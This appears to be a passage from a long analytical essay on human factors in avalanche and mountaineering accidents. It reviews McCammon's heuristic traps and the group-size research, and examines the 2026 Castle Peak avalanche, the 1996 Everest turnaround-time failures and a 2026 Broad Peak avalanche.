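Marengo, Monaci and Miceli (2017), in *Winter recreationists' self-reported likelihood of skiing backcountry slopes*, put similar scenarios to 376 people in northern Italy, 84% of them men. Higher danger ratings and steeper slopes made participants less willing to ski. Familiarity, existing tracks, having safety equipment and having been in an avalanche accident made them more willing. Marengo and colleagues suggest that surviving an accident builds confidence, though bolder people may have more accidents in the first place.

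The two experiments found similar results for familiarity but opposite results for tracks. The American students preferred an untracked slope, while the Italians were more willing to ski a tracked one. Johnson and colleagues count both results as evidence for scarcity, but the Italian result fits social proof much better. The American preference doesn't establish scarcity either, because McCammon's version of the trap requires competition for untracked snow, and people may want it simply because it is better to ski.

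One of Furman's descriptions told participants that they were highly committed to skiing the line and then asked how likely they were to ski it, which nearly gives them the answer. A person may also be right to prefer a familiar slope, because familiarity can bring useful knowledge. The experiments therefore show that a cue changes stated intentions, but not that the change is a mistake.

People are also poor at predicting how they will act in a situation unlike their current one. In *A scoping review of human factors in avalanche decision-making*, Hetland, Hetland and colleagues (2025) raise this as a general weakness of such surveys. Someone answering questions at home isn't cold, three hours into a climb, or keeping friends waiting for an answer.

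In a 2021 paper, Mannberg and colleagues asked whether a desire for social status, a motive close to McCammon's acceptance trap, leads backcountry skiers and snowboarders to take excessive risks. This motive is broader than men wanting to impress women, since a skier might want respect from friends of either sex or from strangers online. Researchers can't randomly assign people a desire for status, so a survey that linked it to risk-taking would not show which came first, or whether a taste for excitement produced both.

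### Group size

Group size is the only factor here for which researchers have compared accidents with counts of ordinary tours. Zweifel made this comparison for Switzerland and for South Tyrol in northern Italy in *Group dynamics among recreationists traveling in avalanche terrain* (2015), and published the study with four colleagues in 2016. The Swiss tour data covered 12,847 groups and came from sign-in boards near Davos, experts' counts in the field and a mountaineering website. In South Tyrol, researchers questioned 1,927 groups at 22 popular starting points during one week in February 2011. Zweifel compared these figures with ten years of accidents, 446 in Switzerland and 91 in South Tyrol.

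In the table below, a relative risk of 2 means a group of that size is twice as likely as a pair to have an accident on a tour. The last column shows what would happen if each extra person simply added the same small chance of triggering a slide.

| Group size | Share of Swiss groups | Share of Swiss accidents | Relative risk, Switzerland | Relative risk, South Tyrol | If each person added equal risk |
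|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 8% | 0.36 | 1.53 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 41% | 35% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16% | 16% | 1.24 | 2.27 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8% | 11% | 1.54 | 3.78 | 2 |
| 5 | 3% | 7% | 2.30 | 3.22 | 2.5 |
| 6 or more | 9% | 23% | About 3 | 4.77 | 3 or more |

Zweifel reports the Swiss risk for groups of six or more as 10.60, but his percentages give about 3. The results for groups of three in Switzerland and for people travelling alone in South Tyrol could be due to chance. In both places, groups of four or more had a clearly higher risk than pairs.

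Accident counts alone would not have shown this. Pairs have the most accidents of any group size, but only because so many people tour in pairs.

The usual explanations for the higher risk are partly social. The American reference entry *group size* mentions greater tolerance of risk and difficulties with communication and decisions. It also gives a mechanical explanation, that more people touch more of the slope and so are more likely to hit a weak spot. The Swiss figures stay close to the last column of the table, so the mechanical explanation could account for nearly all of the increase. The South Tyrol figures, which come from only 91 accidents, are higher, so bad group decisions could explain more of the increase there. Only the social explanation could apply to AI labs, because adding people to a meeting has no comparable physical effect.

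Data on people touring alone provide a check on McCammon's method and illustrate how a high exposure score can accompany a low accident rate. In his data, their accidents showed more hazard signs than those of parties of four, which seemed to suggest worse judgement. In the Swiss data, they had the lowest risk of an accident. Both can be true if one person is less likely to trigger a slope, so that it takes worse conditions to produce an accident. However, the comparison spans two countries, and people alone may not report minor slides. A low chance of triggering a slide does not make touring alone wise, since nobody is there to dig the person out.

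Zweifel's counts are also limited because they came from particular places and from people willing to sign a board or post online, while the Swiss accidents came from the whole country. Large groups may also choose different routes or days, which the comparison doesn't account for. *Analysis of avalanche risk factors in backcountry terrain* (Techel, Zweifel and Winkler, 2015) likewise combined Swiss accident data with data on how often people tour. Extending that approach to familiarity or goal commitment would be harder, because an observer can count people at a trailhead but has to ask them what they know and how badly they want to reach the summit.

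### GPS tracks and recent work

GPS tracking records what people do on days when nothing goes wrong. High Country News reported early results from a project in which skiers and snowboarders recorded their routes on a phone app and answered a survey afterwards. The project began in the winter of 2013–14, and over two seasons more than 400 people from the United States, Canada and Europe contributed over 1,000 tracks. Experts skied similarly steep slopes whether the forecast danger was Moderate, Considerable or High.

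This is hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which the danger rating mattered more than any other factor. People may say they respond to the forecast and then largely ignore it. But the experts did make small changes, such as avoiding northeast-facing slopes, and a skier can avoid a weak layer by choosing a slope that faces another way, even if it is no gentler. The tracks also leave out anyone who saw a High rating and stayed at home, so even a study of safe tours can miss the most cautious decisions. These early results also don't include tests of the individual traps.

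*The Impact of Avalanche Education on Risk Perception, Confidence, and Decision-Making* (2022) surveyed 184 skiers and snowboarders before and after a ten-hour avalanche course in Montana. Both times, they rated photographs of slopes, with the danger rating held at Moderate. After the course they judged the slopes riskier, were less willing to ski the ambiguous ones, and were more confident in their judgements. This is better evidence on training than a count of trained victims, although the study had no comparison group and the second survey came within days of the course. It doesn't show how the same people behaved later in the winter, when greater confidence might have mattered more.

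Most research in the field is weaker than this. Hetland and colleagues found 70 peer-reviewed papers on human factors in avalanche decisions up to the end of 2022. Fifty used convenience samples (whoever was easy to recruit), and only three sampled people at random. Six dealt with social factors or group decisions. People who answer avalanche surveys tend to be interested in avalanche safety, so they may not represent people who never read a forecast.

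McCammon has continued to work mainly from accidents. With McNeil, McCammon (2024) examined fatal accidents among American backcountry skiers and snowboarders from 1974 to May 2024. McCammon (2025), in *Beyond decision making*, used that work to argue that skilled people increasingly die in the kinds of places their training taught them to avoid. This argument also lacks a denominator, the number of skilled people who went out. Birkeland and colleagues have estimated that winter backcountry recreation in the western United States grew about eightfold between 1995 and 2017. With that much growth, more skilled people could die even if each had become safer.

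McCammon's explanation of accidents has changed more than his data. He now calls the evidence on teaching human factors inconclusive and says some indirect data suggest that the teaching is counterproductive. He asks, "Why did that action make sense in that moment?" rather than why victims failed to make a better decision. He borrows the idea of drift from research on industrial accidents. In drift, people raise their goals and look for ways to save effort, and a series of reasonable adjustments gradually uses up their margin of safety. This is a promising way to think about experienced groups, but he presents it as a basis for tools he is still developing, and it has not yet been tested in the way the original traps were.

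### How strong the case is for each trap

There is good evidence from two regions that larger groups have more accidents per tour, but it has not been proven that they make worse decisions.

**Familiarity** is plausible, and the best supported of the psychological traps. It was associated with higher exposure scores in the accidents McCammon studied, and it made people more willing to ski a slope in experiments in two countries. But studies have not shown that people trust familiar slopes more than they should, or that this leads to accidents.

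**Goal commitment** is also plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner. McCammon's result for it held up when he checked it against posted danger ratings. The one experiment that tested commitment adds little because of the wording of its question.

**Social proof** is unproven. In the Italian experiment, tracks made people more willing to ski, which supports it, but the American participants preferred untracked snow. McCammon's results fit social facilitation better than social proof.

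**Scarcity** is also unproven, though it is easy to recognise on a powder morning. McCammon had few cases, mostly from more dangerous days, so they cannot settle the question. A convincing test would offer people equally good snow on equally dangerous slopes and vary only whether someone else was about to ski it.

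## The Castle Peak avalanche of February 2026

On 17 February 2026, an avalanche near Lake Tahoe killed nine members of a guided ski party of 15, more than any other avalanche in California's modern history. The slide came off the north side of Perry Peak, close to the better-known Castle Peak, and accounts use both names. McCammon had to infer from old accident reports what victims could have known, but researchers studying this accident can use dated public forecasts, the guiding company's own forecast for the morning, a guide's GPS track and the accounts of two survivors. The main gap in this evidence is the reasoning of the guides, three of whom died.

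### Three days at Frog Lake

Blackbird Mountain Guides, a company from nearby Truckee, took two groups to the Frog Lake huts on Sunday 15 February. Two of the clients, Anton Auzans and Jim Hamilton, later told The New York Times what happened, in interviews that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *‘Avalanche!’*. By their account, one group was eight women who were old friends, the other was three men, and each group had two guides. The huts stand at 7,600 feet, three miles from the road, and the weather on the way in was clear.

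At 7:45 that morning, the Sierra Avalanche Center, which forecasts for the region, had issued an avalanche watch lasting until 5 a.m. on Tuesday. The version of the watch in the National Weather Service's *Alpine County Alerts* (2026) predicted High danger from Monday evening through Tuesday night, and the trip was due to end on Tuesday. There had been no big storm for six weeks, and the clients, who had each paid almost $1,500, were hoping for powder. Hamilton said the guides told him not to worry because they knew how to pick safe terrain.

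On Monday, with nearly a foot of new snow on the ground, the guides took their clients to a 25-degree slope, gentler than the 30 to 45 degrees at which most avalanches release. Hamilton called the skiing "epic" and never felt in danger. The same day, Blackbird posted a video warning of "a particularly weak layer in many northerly aspects" (Streeter, 2026, *A sombre perspective from skiers who got out as a doomed group*).

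On Tuesday morning the guides met behind closed doors, then told the clients they had to leave before conditions got worse. They cancelled a planned ski run and ruled out the steep gully they had come in by. A treed slope to the southeast and a one-lane road to the east were other ways out, but both were longer and ended far from the cars. The guides chose to go around the back of Perry Peak. Auzans and Hamilton said nobody mentioned staying at the huts.

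The two groups set out as one party of 15, in gusts of more than 50 mph. They covered less than a mile in the first hour. On steeper slopes, the guides sometimes had people cross one at a time. The party reached the ridge at about 10, skied down the north side, and by 10:45 was at the bottom of a gentle valley with a mile of easy climbing ahead. Hamilton couldn't get his boot into his binding, so the rear guide waited with him while the others went on.

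The avalanche fell about 400 vertical feet and buried all 13 people ahead of Hamilton and the guide. Auzans forced his way out, and another man had kept an airway open to the surface. Hamilton, Auzans and the guide then dug out two women alive from about four feet down. The next two people they reached were dead. Around noon, with seven people still missing and another slide possible, they stopped searching to move the survivors to safety.

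The avalanche probably struck around 11 a.m. Auzans called 911 at 11:30, which some accounts give as the time of the slide, but he thought at least half an hour had already passed. Rescuers arrived at about 5:30 p.m. The avalanche killed three guides and six of the eight friends.

### The danger rating that morning

Press accounts differ on the official danger level. The forecasts archived in Schwartz's *20260217 California* (2026) show that it was High. PlanetSki's *Report into Worst US Ski Avalanche Published* (2026) gives it as Considerable, the third of five levels, but that was Monday's rating.

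| Day | Danger rating | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 15 February | 2 Moderate | Watch from 7:45 a.m. |
| Monday 16 February | 3 Considerable | Watch continues |
| Tuesday 17 February | 4 High at all elevations | Warning from 5:00 a.m. Tuesday to 5:00 a.m. Thursday |

Tuesday's bulletin, issued at 6:29 a.m., recommended against travel "in, near, or below avalanche terrain". Schwartz, the forecaster on duty, added that large slides could run down through trees, that open creeks were widespread below 8,000 feet, that visibility would be extremely poor and that rescuers might be badly delayed. All of these warnings proved relevant within hours, though a forecast for a whole mountain range lists many hazards and it is easy to pick out the right ones afterwards. The advice not to travel, however, was at the top of the page and did not depend on which hazard would prove fatal.

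### Three investigations

The Sierra Avalanche Center published its final report in early April. SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9* quotes it at length. The center's investigators criticised three things:

- **Route.** The party went through the runout zone of an avalanche path, the ground where sliding snow comes to rest, when an avalanche was "likely to very likely".
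- **Spacing.** Accepted practice is to expose one person at a time, and 13 people were on the path together. Rescuers later found eight bodies within an area 20 feet square.
- **Group size.** The investigators cited research showing that groups of four or more are more likely to be caught.

The party's close spacing probably contributed most to the death toll. If the party had crossed one at a time, the avalanche would most likely have caught one person and left 14 to dig. Instead, two people escaped it and had to search for everyone else, soon with help from a third who had freed himself. The investigators could not tell whether the party or the storm triggered the avalanche. They also relied heavily on Auzans and Hamilton, who were at the back and had no part in planning the route.

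Don Sharaf, an avalanche professional with 35 years' experience, had more evidence. He used guide records, GPS tracks and interviews for a report that Blackbird commissioned in April and released on 9 August. According to Blackbird Mountain Guides' *Statements and Reports* (2026), he found that the party was crossing ground of only 10 to 11 degrees when the snow hit it. The GPS track of Nicole Choo, one of the guides, suggested two or three attempts to cross a creek to ground farther from the slopes. Open water and vertical banks had probably prevented each crossing.

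According to parts of Sharaf's report quoted in The Inertia, the guides avoided another route, which crossed land whose owners had "aggressively pursued trespassers in past years". Sharaf thought the most likely reason for the tight spacing was that the guides "did not recognize that they were in an avalanche path". Trees stood between them and the start of the slide, the ground looked like what they had just crossed, and a phone map can be impossible to use in a blizzard.

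Blackbird paid for this work, and a path that was hard to see reflects better on the company than a careless crossing. GearJunkie reports that two of the six survivors declined to speak to Sharaf. Still, the GPS track is physical evidence, and at least one outsider had reached the same view months earlier. Dale Atkins, who has worked in avalanche forecasting and rescue in Colorado for five decades, told the Associated Press he suspected the guides didn't realise where they were (Carrier Management, 2026).

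The third investigation, by the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, looked at Blackbird as an employer. On 12 August, the agency cited the company for seven violations and fined it $151,300, as reported in ABC News' *Backcountry guide company faces $150K in fines after state's deadliest avalanche* (2026). KUNR's *Cal/OSHA fines Blackbird Mountain Guides more than $150,000 over deadly avalanche* lists the individual penalties, which add up to that amount. GearJunkie incorrectly reports six citations and $155,300 in fines.

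| Alleged violation | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to correct the "imminent hazard" of travel in avalanche terrain at High danger | $81,000 |
| Failing to identify and assess the dangers of guiding at High danger | $16,200 |
| Failing to assess whether guides needed protective equipment, such as airbags | $16,200 |
| Inadequate training in the company's own risk system and in emergency response | $16,200 |
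| Missing elements in the written safety plan | $16,200 |
| Late reporting of the guides' deaths | $5,000 |
| No written plan for heat illness | $500 |

Only the first two concern the avalanche directly. Cal/OSHA classed the first as "willful", which in part means that an employer knew of a hazard and made no reasonable effort to remove it. In the second, it alleged that Blackbird had no effective procedure for a rise in the rating from Considerable to High and never assessed the risk of combining the two groups.

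Blackbird appealed, so these remain allegations. GearJunkie also wrote that the state had declined to pursue criminal charges, but ABC News reported that a separate Cal/OSHA inquiry into possible charges was still open on 21 August and that the district attorney had the results of the sheriff's investigation. The company had closed by 12 November, and its latest statement on the case was still its announcement of the appeal (Quarnstrom, 2026, *Backcountry Guide Company Behind Tahoe Avalanche Tragedy Closes Business*).

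The three investigations conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they addressed different questions. The avalanche center described what the party did, Sharaf tried to determine what the guides could see, and Cal/OSHA examined what the company had told its guides to do. The company could have had no procedure for High danger, and its guides could also have honestly mistaken a runout zone for safe ground an hour or two into a whiteout.

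### Which traps the record supports

By McCammon's definitions, the party's exposure score was at least two, for recent loading and a posted rating of High. Information about both was available inside the hut. The trees in the slide's path could count as a terrain trap and make the score three. Sharaf disputes that the path was "obvious", and he found no survivor who had heard or felt the snow collapse. So the party's score in the deadliest avalanche in the state's modern history was around or below McCammon's average.

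The best-documented trap cue is deference to the guides, a form of what McCammon called the expert halo. One of the two clients recalled, "I didn't say anything. I'm not an expert" (San Francisco Download, 2026). It is hard to call this a mistake, since Hamilton had been backcountry skiing only four times and all four guides were qualified to teach avalanche courses. In McCammon's data, the leaders who did badly were those with little training. But because the clients deferred and the guides met in private, it seems nobody outside that meeting questioned the decision to leave. The women may have raised doubts that nobody has reported, since they were far more experienced than Hamilton and the two who survived have not spoken publicly.

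Some evidence suggests that goal commitment played a part. The guides kept roughly to an itinerary made before the storm, and they did not take two exits that would have left the party far from its cars. But they also gave up the morning's skiing and changed the route, and they seem to have thought leaving was the cautious choice because the storm was getting worse.

Scarcity could apply only to the start of the trip, when the first big snowfall in six weeks was on its way. By Tuesday nobody was there for the powder. An investigator using McCammon's list could also count acceptance, because the party included both men and women, and social facilitation, because hut staff climbed with the party to the first pass before turning back. But nothing suggests that either trap affected the guides.

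Hindsight distorts some criticisms of the guides more than others. The tight line of skiers looks reckless now that we know the gentle clearing lay under a loaded slope. Atkins argues that to someone who couldn't see the slope, it would have looked like a sensible way to avoid losing people in a whiteout. He applies the same reasoning to the decision to leave, which he thinks many critics might have made themselves in that storm.

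He may be right about the critics. Tom Beckering, who has skied the backcountry for three decades and often stays at Frog Lake, told Streeter that he would have taken the same route if his own party had needed to get out on Tuesday. But the case against leaving did not depend on hindsight, because the center had published its advice before the party set out.

### Ignored hazards and unrecognised ones

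McCammon's exposure score counts the signs of hazard that people could have seen, whether or not they noticed them. It therefore can't show whether a party knew about a hazard and went ahead anyway or failed to recognise it.

There was probably some of each at Frog Lake. In its own forecast that morning, Blackbird rated the danger High at all elevations and told guides to adopt a "MAJOR Step Back" mindset, KUNR reports. Nobody has established whether the four guides read it. They acted as if they knew the danger was high, since they hurried to leave, avoided the gully and spread the party out on steeper ground. "Ignored" may be too harsh a word, because they accepted a general danger they believed they could manage by choosing the right terrain.

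The guides probably never recognised the particular avalanche path where people were killed. The strongest evidence is that they had been sending people across steeper slopes one at a time, but let them bunch up once the ground flattened out. If the guides had simply been careless about spacing, they would have had no reason to space people out earlier that morning.

The two failures need different remedies. People who are ignoring a hazard need someone with the authority to overrule them, or a commitment they can't easily drop. Neither helps people who think they are already on safe ground. They need better maps or better visibility, but more information does little for a party that has seen the danger and decided to accept it.

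If Blackbird had required guides to keep clients at the huts whenever a public warning was in force, the guides would have needed only to check for one at 5 a.m. on Tuesday. They would not have had to find a slope they couldn't see, and their confidence in managing the danger would not have mattered.

Such a rule should be worded so that it doesn't depend on anyone recognising avalanche terrain on the day. "Avoid avalanche terrain when the danger is High" does depend on that, and the guides probably thought they were following it. Schwartz's bulletin partly addressed this problem by telling anyone who travelled to "be certain" that no steeper slopes connected to their route. Nobody can be certain of that in a whiteout, so a party that took the advice literally would have stayed put. A company could also allow an exit that it had checked in clear weather, much as some other guiding operations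 decide in advance which runs are open. According to Streeter, the land trust's website rates the flatter route east as "simple" and the route around Perry Peak as "complex".

Another party at the huts had made a rule of this kind. Kurt Gensheimer, who skied out with Beckering and two other friends on the Sunday, told Streeter that everyone staying there had agreed either to leave by Monday or to sit out the storm until Thursday, so that nobody would travel on the Tuesday. He was speaking after the accident and may have remembered the agreement as clearer than it was. Even so, when Beckering later imagined needing to leave on the Tuesday, he said he would have gone, which is the kind of choice a precommitment is supposed to prevent.

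### What staying would have cost

Blackbird's main reply to Cal/OSHA was that mountain guides work where "conditions change minute to minute" and that this is "not a controlled setting such as construction sites". This is a fair objection to any rule that tries to dictate each turn on a slope, because guides have to respond to wind, snow and tired clients as they find them, and nobody can fence off a mountain range like a construction site.

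The objection that conditions change quickly is weaker against a rule about leaving the hut, because the danger rating did not change by the minute. The avalanche center had signalled the rise two days ahead, and it issued Tuesday's warning for 48 hours. The party also made the decision indoors, with an internet connection, and could have put it off. If anything, quickly changing conditions outside are a reason to make the big decision before going out.

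Staying would have caused little disruption or expense. The huts had food, water and plenty of room, and the hut staff stayed through the storm. The weather cleared on Thursday, so the delay would have been about two days. Clients would have missed work and worried their families, and Blackbird would have had to pay extra wages and perhaps rearrange other trips. Leaving on Tuesday might not have saved the full two days, because the storm closed the interstate over Donner Summit in both directions.

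Thursday would also have carried some danger. More snow had loaded the slope overnight, and crews later dropped water on it from helicopters to make it safe before recovering the bodies. A party leaving that day would still have been wise to take the road east.

A two-day wait for 15 people takes 30 person-days. If each of the nine who died lost 35 years of life, together they lost about 115,000 person-days. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of such a disaster is above roughly 1 in 4,000, even if the days in the hut are worth nothing to anyone. The estimate is crude, but guides would struggle to be sure the risk was below that on a morning when forecasters expected widespread natural avalanches.

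If the party had stayed, the decision would probably have looked like a false stop. The clients would have gone home two days late without skiing the powder they had paid for. There might have been no avalanche if the party's weight was the trigger, and if the slide was natural, the storm would have hidden it. By the time rescuers arrived that evening, two feet of new snow covered the debris, and they could find its edges only by where their boots stopped sinking.

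## Summit fever and turnaround times on Everest and Broad Peak

Summit fever means continuing towards a summit after the conditions for turning back have been met. It can be identified only if the party had decided what would make it turn back, and no public record shows that the guides at Frog Lake had done so. In May 1996, the leaders of two commercial expeditions on Everest had at least discussed a turnaround time. Most of their climbers who reached the summit did so after that time, and five members of the two expeditions died.

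### The turnaround time on 10 May 1996

Three groups left the South Col, the highest camp on the Nepalese side, shortly before midnight on 9 May, according to Roos's article for History.com. Rob Hall, who ran the guiding company Adventure Consultants, led 15 people. Scott Fischer led the party from his own company, Mountain Madness, and the third group was Taiwanese. Many of the clients had paid around $65,000. Their bottled oxygen would run out in the late afternoon, not long before dark. Guides set a turnaround time because a climber who reaches the top at 4 p.m. may feel well enough there but still face most of the descent without light or oxygen.

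The best-known account of the day is *Into Thin Air* (1997) by Jon Krakauer, a journalist who climbed as one of Hall's clients. According to Krakauer, Hall had mentioned both 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. as turnaround times at Base Camp and never said which one applied. The clients assumed Hall would turn them around when the time came. Another client, Lou Kasischke, later maintained that the limit was 1 p.m. Accounts also differ on how firmly Fischer had set a time for his team.

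The climb fell behind schedule early. Parts of the upper route had no fixed ropes, and more than 30 people had to wait while guides installed them. The times below are approximate and come mainly from Krakauer.

| Climber | Role | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchison, Taske and Kasischke | Hall's clients | Turned back at 11:30 a.m. | Survived |
| Krakauer | Hall's client | Summit soon after 1 p.m. | Survived |
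| Harris | Hall's guide | Summit soon after 1 p.m. | Died after going back up to help |
| Beidleman | Fischer's guide | Summit before 1:30 p.m., left after 3 p.m. | Survived |
| Namba | Hall's client | Summit after 2 p.m. | Died |
| Hall | Leader | Summit after 2 p.m., then waited for Hansen | Died |
| Fischer | Leader | Summit at 3:40 p.m. | Died |
| Hansen | Hall's client | Summit at about 4 p.m. | Died |

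A storm caught the climbers on the way down. Three Indian climbers on the Tibetan side also died in it.

Stuart Hutchison, John Taske and Kasischke turned back after Hall told Hutchison at 11:30 a.m. that the summit was still about three hours away. They would have arrived at about 2:30 p.m., after both possible turnaround times. They decided to turn back without an order from Hall. Hall had told his clients before the climb that his word on the mountain would be final, which left nobody with the authority to turn him around.

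On Fischer's team, the guide Neal Beidleman waited on the summit for more than an hour and a half while clients arrived. He had no radio, and Fischer was still somewhere below. Beidleman knew it was late, but he ranked below the other guides, and no one had told him to send paying clients down.

In 1995, Hall had turned back Doug Hansen, a postal worker, within about 100 metres of the summit, and he later phoned him several times to persuade him to try again. During the 1996 climb, Hansen told Krakauer that he felt unwell and was going down, but he carried on after a conversation with Hall that nobody else heard. Hall then waited for him near the summit until two hours after the later of the two possible turnaround times.

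Hall and Fischer were friends and had agreed to climb on the same day and share the work of fixing ropes. They also competed for the same customers. Hall had a record of getting clients up Everest, but none had reached the top in 1995, and Fischer was trying to establish himself as an Everest guide. Krakauer's magazine had negotiated a place for him with Fischer before Hall offered better terms, so both men knew that a national audience would read about the result. Krakauer suspected that neither leader wanted to turn his clients around while the other's clients were still climbing. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because both men died before anyone could ask them.

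### Sunk cost, overconfidence and silence

In *Lessons from Everest* (2002), the management scholar Michael Roberto looked for causes of the disaster in how individuals thought, the relations within each team and how the parts of the climb depended on one another.

The individual errors include the sunk cost effect, the tendency of people to continue because of money, time or effort they cannot recover. Clients near the summit had spent weeks on the mountain and often years preparing. Roberto also thought the leaders were overconfident after earlier successes, and that several seasons of good weather had led them to underestimate storms.

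Roberto found that the teams had little psychological safety, which is a shared belief that members can raise doubts or admit mistakes without being punished. Many clients barely knew each other. Beidleman was conscious of his junior position, and Fischer's senior guide, Anatoli Boukreev, kept some of his concerns to himself. Several people later wrote that they had felt uneasy that day but said nothing.

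Roberto's third cause was the way one delay on the climb quickly led to others. Missing ropes forced climbers to queue, they used up oxygen while they waited, and the shortage left them weaker when the storm arrived. He argued that the three causes reinforced each other. An overconfident leader is less dangerous if someone is willing to contradict him, and starting the rope work late matters less if the party will turn back on time.

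His account of silence has good support, because people on both teams described it themselves. The sunk cost explanation is harder to assess, because Hutchison, Taske and Kasischke had paid similar fees and spent the same weeks on the mountain as the clients who kept going. Sunk costs may have tempted everybody, but they can't explain why only some turned back.

Climbers can also have a reasonable motive for carrying on that looks like sunk-cost thinking from outside. A client who is two hours below the summit needs only two more hours of climbing to reach it. After turning back, the same client would need another fee, another two months and another spell of good weather. Because reaching the summit now takes less time and money, carrying on could make sense even to someone who ignored everything already spent. The mistake may have been to weigh only what was still needed against the pleasure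 of the summit, and leave out the increased danger of the descent.

### When the goal becomes the problem

D. Christopher Kayes, who studies learning in organisations, gave a different account in a 2004 paper and in the book *Destructive Goal Pursuit* (2006). He argued that people can identify with a goal so closely that evidence against it makes them try harder. He called this "goalodicy", from "goal" and "theodicy", the attempt to justify faith in God despite evil. The climber justifies present suffering by the future achievement, so each setback becomes another reason to reach the top.

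Kayes argues that the narrow goal also stopped the teams from learning. They had prepared to get people up a known route under a strong leader, but by early afternoon they needed to get slow, tired people down before dark. Clients who depended on Hall or Fischer for decisions were poorly placed to notice the change. The clearest example is Beck Weathers, a client of Hall's who stopped early in the morning because he could hardly see. Hall told him to wait until Hall returned. Weathers kept his promise to wait for most of the day, turned down chances to descend with others, and was still high on the mountain when the storm hit. He survived with severe frostbite.

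Roberto's account suggests that a team should check its leader's judgement. Kayes suggests changing the goal itself, for instance by counting only a return to camp as success. Kayes's theory describes Hansen well, but strong identification with a summit must also be common among climbers who turn back in time or reach the top early and return safely. Unless researchers compare these climbers with those who miss their turnaround times, they can't tell whether strong identification makes people miss them or is normal for anyone who attempts Everest.

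### Survivors' books and hindsight

In *Into Hot Air* (2008), Michael Elmes and Bob Frame objected to this way of explaining the disaster. They argued that management scholars had relied on books by survivors, who wrote them knowing who had died. The scholars had also focused on the errors of a few individuals and paid too little attention to the commercial business that had brought so many people to the same ridge on the same day.

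The books have serious weaknesses as evidence. Krakauer's *Into Thin Air* and Boukreev's *The Climb* (1997) disagree about whether Boukreev was right to descend ahead of his clients, and each author had a reputation to defend. Lack of oxygen also affected what people saw. Krakauer first reported that the guide Andy Harris had reached the tents on the South Col and then disappeared. He later learned that he had actually spoken to Martin Adams, a client of Fischer's, and that Harris had never come down.

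Hindsight affects how people interpret even the accurate details. If the storm had arrived six hours later, people might remember Hall's long wait for Hansen as loyalty to his client. Writers had little reason to study earlier expeditions that passed their turnaround times and returned safely.

The summit times are less open to this objection, because several people recorded or remembered them and nobody disputes the broad order. So there is good evidence that the climbers had no clear limit and that many reached the top after 2 p.m., but much weaker evidence about why they did so.

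### Are late summits more deadly?

*Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006* (Firth, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) compares when climbers who died and climbers who returned safely reached the summit by the standard routes. It uses the Himalayan Database, which the journalist Elizabeth Hawley built from decades of interviews with expeditions.

| | First quarter had arrived by | Half had arrived by | Three quarters had arrived by |
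|---|---|---|---|
| Survived the descent | 8:00–8:59 a.m. | 9:00–9:59 a.m. | 11:00–11:59 a.m. |
| Died | 11:00–11:59 a.m. | 1:00–1:59 p.m. | 4:00–4:59 p.m. |

Climbers who summited later were more likely to die. By some point between 11 a.m. and noon, about three quarters of the survivors had reached the top, compared with only a quarter of those who died. If both groups reached those fractions at the same time, the odds of dying were about nine times higher for climbers who summited after that time.

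*Updates to Mortality on Mount Everest* (Dodge, Zheng and colleagues) reports 2,540 successful ascents and 45 deaths on the descent for spring climbs by the standard routes between 1982 and 2006. Splitting them in the same proportions gives rough death rates of 0.6% for people who reached the summit before late morning and 5% for those who arrived later.

This does not prove that lateness caused the deaths. Witnesses reported profound exhaustion more often than any other symptom in people who died above 8,000 metres, and Firth and colleagues treat a late summit as an early sign of that exhaustion. Many late climbers may have been slow because they were already ill, often with swelling of the brain caused by altitude. Turning them around earlier would have spared them some climbing but would not have saved all of them. Of the 94 people who died after climbing above 8,000 metres, 16 had already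 turned back below the summit.

The figures also show how little a fixed turnaround time can achieve. Even if everyone had obeyed a 2 p.m. limit, it would not have affected at least half of the people who died, because they had reached the summit before then. A late-morning limit would have stopped about three quarters of the people who died, but it would also have stopped many others. Among the 2,540 ascents, it would have turned back roughly 660 people to prevent at most 34 deaths, so about 19 of every 20 people it stopped would have got down safely anyway. Many climbers would still consider a 1 in 20 chance of death a good reason to stop.

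Everest has since become safer. Dodge and colleagues found that the death rate for climbers descending from the summit in spring, excluding Sherpas, fell from 3.0% in 1982–2006 to 0.8% in 2007–2024. They suggest that better forecasts, fixed ropes, improved oxygen equipment and more support from Sherpas may explain the drop. They didn't repeat the comparison of summit times, so nobody has shown whether arriving late is still so much more dangerous. The mountain is also far busier. Alan Arnette, a mountaineer who has covered Everest for more than two decades, reports 861 summits and eight deaths for 2024.

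Storms like the one in 1996 cause only a minority of deaths. Firth and colleagues judged that worsening weather contributed to 14 of the 56 May deaths they examined from 1975 to 2006. Among the 117 deaths from 2007 to 2024, Dodge and colleagues identified one in which weather may have been a direct cause. A climber who summits late in good weather is still exhausted and short of oxygen, so a good forecast removes only some of the danger.

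The data offer less support for two other popular explanations for the 1996 disaster. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) found that among people making their first attempt on Everest, the share who reached the summit rose from about a third in 1990–2005 to about two thirds in 2006–2019.

Climbers who had previously attempted another peak in Nepal were somewhat more likely to reach the top (67.6% against 61.5% in the later period) but no less likely to die. The database doesn't record climbs in places such as Alaska or the Andes, so some of the "inexperienced" climbers had probably climbed a good deal elsewhere. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that inexperienced clients are the main problem.

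**Crowding.** In 2019, about two thirds of summit bids took place on two days. The death rate was 1.0% on those days and 1.2% on the others, and in 2018 nobody who made a summit bid died. But Huey and colleagues note that crowds form when the weather is good, which could hide any harm from queues. Two seasons with so few deaths also provide too little data to rule out a moderate effect. Crowding clearly delayed people in 1996, when the ropes were not ready, but it does not seem to be especially deadly in an ordinary modern season.

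### Ten deaths on Broad Peak

On 30 July 2026, an avalanche killed ten climbers on Broad Peak, an 8,047-metre mountain in Pakistan. They included Nirmal Purja, who had become famous in 2019 for climbing all 14 peaks above 8,000 metres in 189 days. Seven of the ten were guides. The climbers belonged to four independent teams, each with a different operator, and had no overall leader. Arnette (2026) reported this in *No Survivors on Broad Peak*, correcting early reports of one group led by Purja.

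GPS data establish the time fairly precisely. Purja's tracker was at about 6,170 metres, near Camp 2, at 5:33 a.m. and at about 6,660 metres just before 9 a.m., according to National Geographic's *How Nims Purja’s Himalayan climb ended in deadly disaster* (2026). Half an hour later it was more than 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) lower.

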